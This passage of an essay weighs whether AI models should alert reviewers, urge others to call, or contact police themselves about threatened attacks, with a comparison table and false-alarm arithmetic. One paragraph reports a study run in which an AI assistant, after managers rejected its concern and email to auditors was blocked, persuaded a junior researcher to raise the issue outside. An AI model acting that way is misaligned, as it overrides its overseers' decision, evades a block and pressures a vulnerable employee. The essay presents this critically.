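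O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* adds a political objection. Once people know that an AI can inform the police, legislators will almost certainly require it to do so. The duty might also spread to lesser offences. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss two examples from earlier research, a smart speaker that records a terrorist plot and a smart house that calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. Most of the work needed to build the second system is already done once a company has built the first. But legislators can already make companies report users through their employees, so preventing the AI from contacting the authorities itself only partly protects against such duties.

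### Three compromises

Two cases show how the alternatives differ. In one, a user writes that he is in a concert hall's car park with a rifle and will go in when the doors open in ten minutes. In the other, a user writes that he will attack a concert in three weeks.

| Response | Ten minutes left | Three weeks left |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the provider's reviewers | Works only if someone is on duty and can reach the local police | Leaves time for a second look and a referral |
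| Urge someone to call | Can work at once if a witness is using the chatbot, but rarely if the attacker is | A witness can call or ask for advice |
| Let the AI call if lives are in immediate danger | May produce the only call anyone makes | Doesn't apply |

Alerting reviewers is clearly best when there are three weeks left. An agent that called the police itself would gain a few hours it didn't need and lose the chance for reviewers to catch a mistake. An agent that alerted reviewers could also give them more than a detector's score, by explaining which messages worried it and what innocent explanation it had considered. The provider would have to set up the alert carefully, because AI assistants usually raise concerns with the user, which in this case would warn the suspect.

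Slavkovik and colleagues propose escalating reports about companies from internal compliance staff to an independent auditor and then a regulator. Urgent reports may skip the first step. Reports about users could similarly go from the provider's reviewers to independent threat assessors and then the police. In the car-park case, even reviewers on duty might need most of the ten minutes to find out which city the user was in.

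Urging someone to call works best when the user is a witness. If the man's sister pasted his message into a chatbot, it could tell her to call the emergency number immediately. She could tell the dispatcher what he looked like and whether he owned a rifle, and the dispatcher would know how to handle her call. If there were three weeks left, the chatbot could help her write down what he had said and when. If the man himself is the user, the chatbot can still urge him to put the gun down and call a crisis line, which might work if he is wavering.

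An agent can take this too far by searching a user's contacts for somebody to persuade to make the report for it, which is very different from advising a sister who asks for help. In one of the runs by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 acted as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. Managers had rejected its concern about a safety claim, and the system had blocked its email to outside auditors. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was afraid of losing her career. It sent her the evidence, reminded her that other companies were relying on the claim, and helped her word a question that she posted to them. It also warned her of the risks and said she didn't have to act.

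A narrow exception for immediate danger to life would allow the AI to call about the man in the car park, but role-players and hoaxers write the same thing. Suppose 1,000 users a year send a message like his and one of them means it. If the AI recognised the real message and correctly dismissed 99 percent of the harmless ones, it would make about ten false calls and one correct one, so about 9 percent of its calls would be correct. If it dismissed only 95 percent, it would make about 50 false calls, and only 2 percent would be correct. Because officers would arrive armed and in a hurry, a false call might do as much harm as a tenth of a death. If a call about a real attacker saves two lives on average, the reporting threshold is then 4.8 percent, which only the more accurate AI would meet.

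No published test shows which of these a current model resembles. A provider could find out without letting the AI call the police. The AI would record every call it would have made, and reviewers would check each record immediately and call the police themselves if the danger looked real. If the records justified letting the AI call as an exception, it should still have to tell the dispatcher that it is an AI, pass on the user's exact words and give the number of an employee on duty.
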